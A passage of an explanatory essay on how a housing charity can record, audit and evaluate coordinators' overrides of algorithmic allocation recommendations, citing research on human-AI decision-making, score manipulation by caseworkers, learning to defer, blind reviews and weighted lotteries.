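Because Ruth's income is dated, the coordinator knows to ask whether Ruth has found work since June. The missing answer about stairs matters if Room 9 is on the third floor. The last line names the person who would otherwise be easiest to forget.

The list contains facts the coordinator can check, because general explanations of the software's answer may not help much. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on explainable AI (XAI), found that adding explanations to AI support improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Dates and missing answers at least give the coordinator something to ask Ruth about, though this research doesn't show that they would help.

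### Reason codes

When a coordinator overrides a recommendation, she should choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence naming the fact behind it.

| Reason | Example | What to do if it keeps coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or old data | Ruth started a job in August | Ask about income again before each vacancy |
| Fact missing from the form | Karim starts dialysis on Monday | Add a question for everyone |
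| Aim missing from the rule | Two brothers want to live near each other | Managers decide how much this should count |
| Legal or safety limit | Ruth's violent former partner lives next door | Make the software rule out such rooms |
| Other | | Read every one |

A refusal needs its own code, because a coordinator who offers Ruth the room and hears "no" hasn't overridden anything.

Suppose coordinators made 7 of the year's 20 overrides because the recommended person couldn't climb the stairs. The form has no question about stairs, so other people have probably ended up in unsuitable rooms because no coordinator happened to notice. The charity should add the question and use the answers to match people to floors. Many Swedish overrides were made because of eligibility rules, and that problem needed a similar fix.

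Even when many override notes give the same reason, it may be an excuse. If seven notes say that a client "seems motivated", the manager should ask the coordinators what they observed. If, for example, those clients kept all their appointments, the charity could record attendance for everyone and check whether it predicts anything, but it shouldn't give extra points for attendance before then.

If only overrides need a reason, as in Poland, accepting the recommendation becomes the easier choice. The charity could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a one-sentence reason for a random fifth of accepted recommendations.

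### Overrides that leave no record

A worker can avoid the override button by changing the answers entered into the algorithm, as some Polish counsellors have. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) describe this practice at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, where they spent eight months, attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people.

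Every six months, caseworkers there assessed each foster child with CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), which covers the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days. The state used the answers both to assess the child's mental health and to set foster parents' pay. Greater needs meant higher pay, so a foster parent who helped a child recover could expect a pay cut. When foster parents objected to the rate, caseworkers raised the scores to increase it. Half of the interviewees said new caseworkers learned to do this from colleagues and through experience.

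*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives more examples from a two-year study of the same child welfare system. One child fell seriously ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to give up work to care for the child. The assessment looked back only 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. In other cases, the software might recommend a residential centre when none had space, so staff changed the scores to allow a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped for the child.

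Raising the scores before the holidays anticipated a real need, but changing them to fit the available beds hid a shortage, because the records then showed that a child needed only a group home. Saxena and Guha conclude that the data no longer reflected children's mental health needs.

Neither study counted the altered scores. Only two of the 20 interviewees in the later study were case managers. Most of the others were supervisors or consultants, who may have been describing what their colleagues did. The two studies also seem to share many interviewees, so they don't independently confirm each other.

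A low recorded override rate doesn't prove that staff usually follow the software's recommendations. Suppose a charity's coordinators fill 100 vacancies and record 3 overrides. In another 12 cases, they change an answer until the software picks the person they prefer. The recorded override rate is 3%, but the coordinators have departed from the original recommendation 15% of the time. A later backtest would count those 12 cases as agreement, and software trained on them would learn from false answers.

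The charity can find many such cases by saving the first recommendation and logging every answer changed afterwards. A late change may be proper, since correcting old files is part of a coordinator's job. If 18 of 20 late changes favour the coordinator's own clients, someone else should ask a sample of those clients the same questions again. The pattern could still be innocent, because coordinators look hardest for errors when someone they are worried about gets a low score.

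The log won't show manipulation by experienced staff who know in advance which answers earn points. Repeating a random sample of interviews may reveal it, though people's circumstances and answers also change for honest reasons. It is better to remove the motive by making open overrides easy and not using one assessment for several purposes. The agency's leaders refused to turn 7ei, another tool staff used to track children's progress, into a single index because they thought people were more likely to manipulate assessments tied to one number.

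### When a person improves on the software

Whether the final decision should rest with a person depends partly on who decides better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g ≈ (M₁ − M₂)/s

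where M₁ and M₂ are the two average results and s is the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
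| AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In one set of experiments in the review, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

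*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later analysis that used AI agents to search for papers and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis covers only generative AI and excludes the simple predictive models and rule-based aids that a small charity is most likely to use. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review, likewise found that clinicians working with language models didn't always outperform AI alone.

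These averages are probably a poor guide to how well a coordinator decides after hearing something that isn't in the file. Participants in experiments also rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 gave participants feedback on outcomes. When the AI explained its advice, people who got feedback tended to do better with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero), while people without feedback did worse (g = −0.31).

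No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But it takes the charity little effort to tell a coordinator how things turned out for both the person she chose and the one she passed over.

### Sending only some cases to people

In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Another option is to divide up the cases. In "learning to defer", developers train software both to make predictions and to recognise the cases it should leave to a person. If mistakes all cost the same, it should defer when

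q_person − q_software > c

where each q is the chance of a correct decision in that type of case and c is the cost of the person's time, measured on the same scale.

Suppose c is 5 percentage points. For applicants under 25, the software is right 60% of the time and coordinators 55%, so the software should keep those cases even though it is often wrong. For people who have just left hospital, the software is right 80% of the time and coordinators 95%, so it should defer to the coordinators. A simpler system that handed over the cases where its predictions were least certain would make the wrong choice for both groups.

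Most tests of these methods have little to do with social services. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) used image classification, offensive language and chest X-rays. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still relies on synthetic data and standard benchmarks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with two problems a charity would also face: human reviewers get overloaded, and the system gets feedback only on the cases it sends them.

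*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* offers the proposal closest to social work. On child protection hotlines, the software would give no advice in cases where experienced workers consistently make the same decision. This may stop workers from treating the software's agreement as independent confirmation. The paper acknowledges that consistent decisions can also reflect a shared prejudice. The evaluation used hotline screening data rather than live use, and the approach still seems untested in a working social service.

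With 100 vacancies a year, the charity couldn't estimate its coordinators' accuracy for each type of case. It could instead set fixed triggers for a full review, such as a missing answer, information more than 30 days old, or a gap of less than 3 points between the top two scores. Someone should still consider the remaining cases before making an offer. Otherwise, the charity may be making solely automated decisions, which the GDPR restricts.

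### Checking the results

The charity should record the same outcome for everyone, including people who didn't get a room, at the same interval after the decision. For example, it could record whether each person has a stable home six months later.

Suppose coordinators make 60 overrides in three years, and 33 of the people they choose, or 55%, have a good outcome. The standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45/60) ≈ 0.064

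and the 95% interval is 55% plus or minus 1.96 × 6.4 points, or roughly 42% to 68%. That is too wide to distinguish the result from 50%. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the charity would need about 380 overrides, which would take it 19 years.

Comparing overrides with accepted recommendations doesn't solve the problem. If 144 of the 240 accepted cases (60%) went well, the overrides did 5 percentage points worse, with an interval from 19 points worse to 9 points better. Even if the difference were precise, the problem of selective labels would remain.

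A blind review can give useful information sooner. Every few months, someone draws a random sample of overridden and accepted cases and removes the recommendation, the decision and the outcome from the files. For each case, two experienced reviewers, preferably from another charity, read the files of two people who could have had the room and choose who should get it. In an overridden case, the two people are the one the software recommended and the one the coordinator chose. In an accepted case, they are the person who got the room and the next in line.

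If all mistakes are equally serious, overrides meet the break-even condition when reviewers prefer the coordinator's choice in more than half of them. Reviewing accepted recommendations can reveal errors that coordinators missed. If reviewers reject 6 of 40 accepted recommendations, the estimated error rate is 15%, with an interval of about 7% to 29%.

Reviewers can be wrong and may share the coordinators' prejudices. They also need any private information that justified an override. Someone has to copy that information into the file but leave out the coordinator's argument for the override, or the reviewers will guess whom she chose.

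Choosing at random gives the strongest evidence on whether overrides help, because the cases where the override stands are then similar, on average, to those where the recommendation stands. When a coordinator proposes an override and the two people's scores are close, the charity could draw lots to decide which stands. It would then compare the two groups of cases on the combined outcomes of both people, including the one who went to the night shelter. It might have only a handful of such cases each year, so it would need to pool results with similar charities.

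The odds don't have to be equal. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, designed lotteries that favour people with greater need but still measure what a service achieves. If p is a person's chance of getting the place, and outcomes vary equally with and without it, the variance of the estimate depends largely on

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

A lottery that gives one person an 80% chance needs roughly 1.6 times as many people as an even draw to be equally precise, and one that gives a 95% chance needs more than five times as many. In tests on data from Allegheny County, Wilder and Welle could often keep 90% of the possible benefit of targeting need while using less than twice the sample of an ordinary trial. The charity could also use uneven odds to test overrides, perhaps giving the person with the higher score a 70% chance.

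There is also a fairness argument for a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that because predictions are uncertain, it is unfair to commit rigidly to their mistakes. This is persuasive when Ruth and Karim are 2 points apart and the score can't reliably separate them. It doesn't justify a draw when one of them has a legal right to the room, would be in danger without it, or clearly needs it more. The charity should tell applicants about the lottery. It should also decide in advance how close two scores must be for a draw, because otherwise a coordinator who dislikes leaving the choice to chance can avoid it by saying that none of her cases is close.
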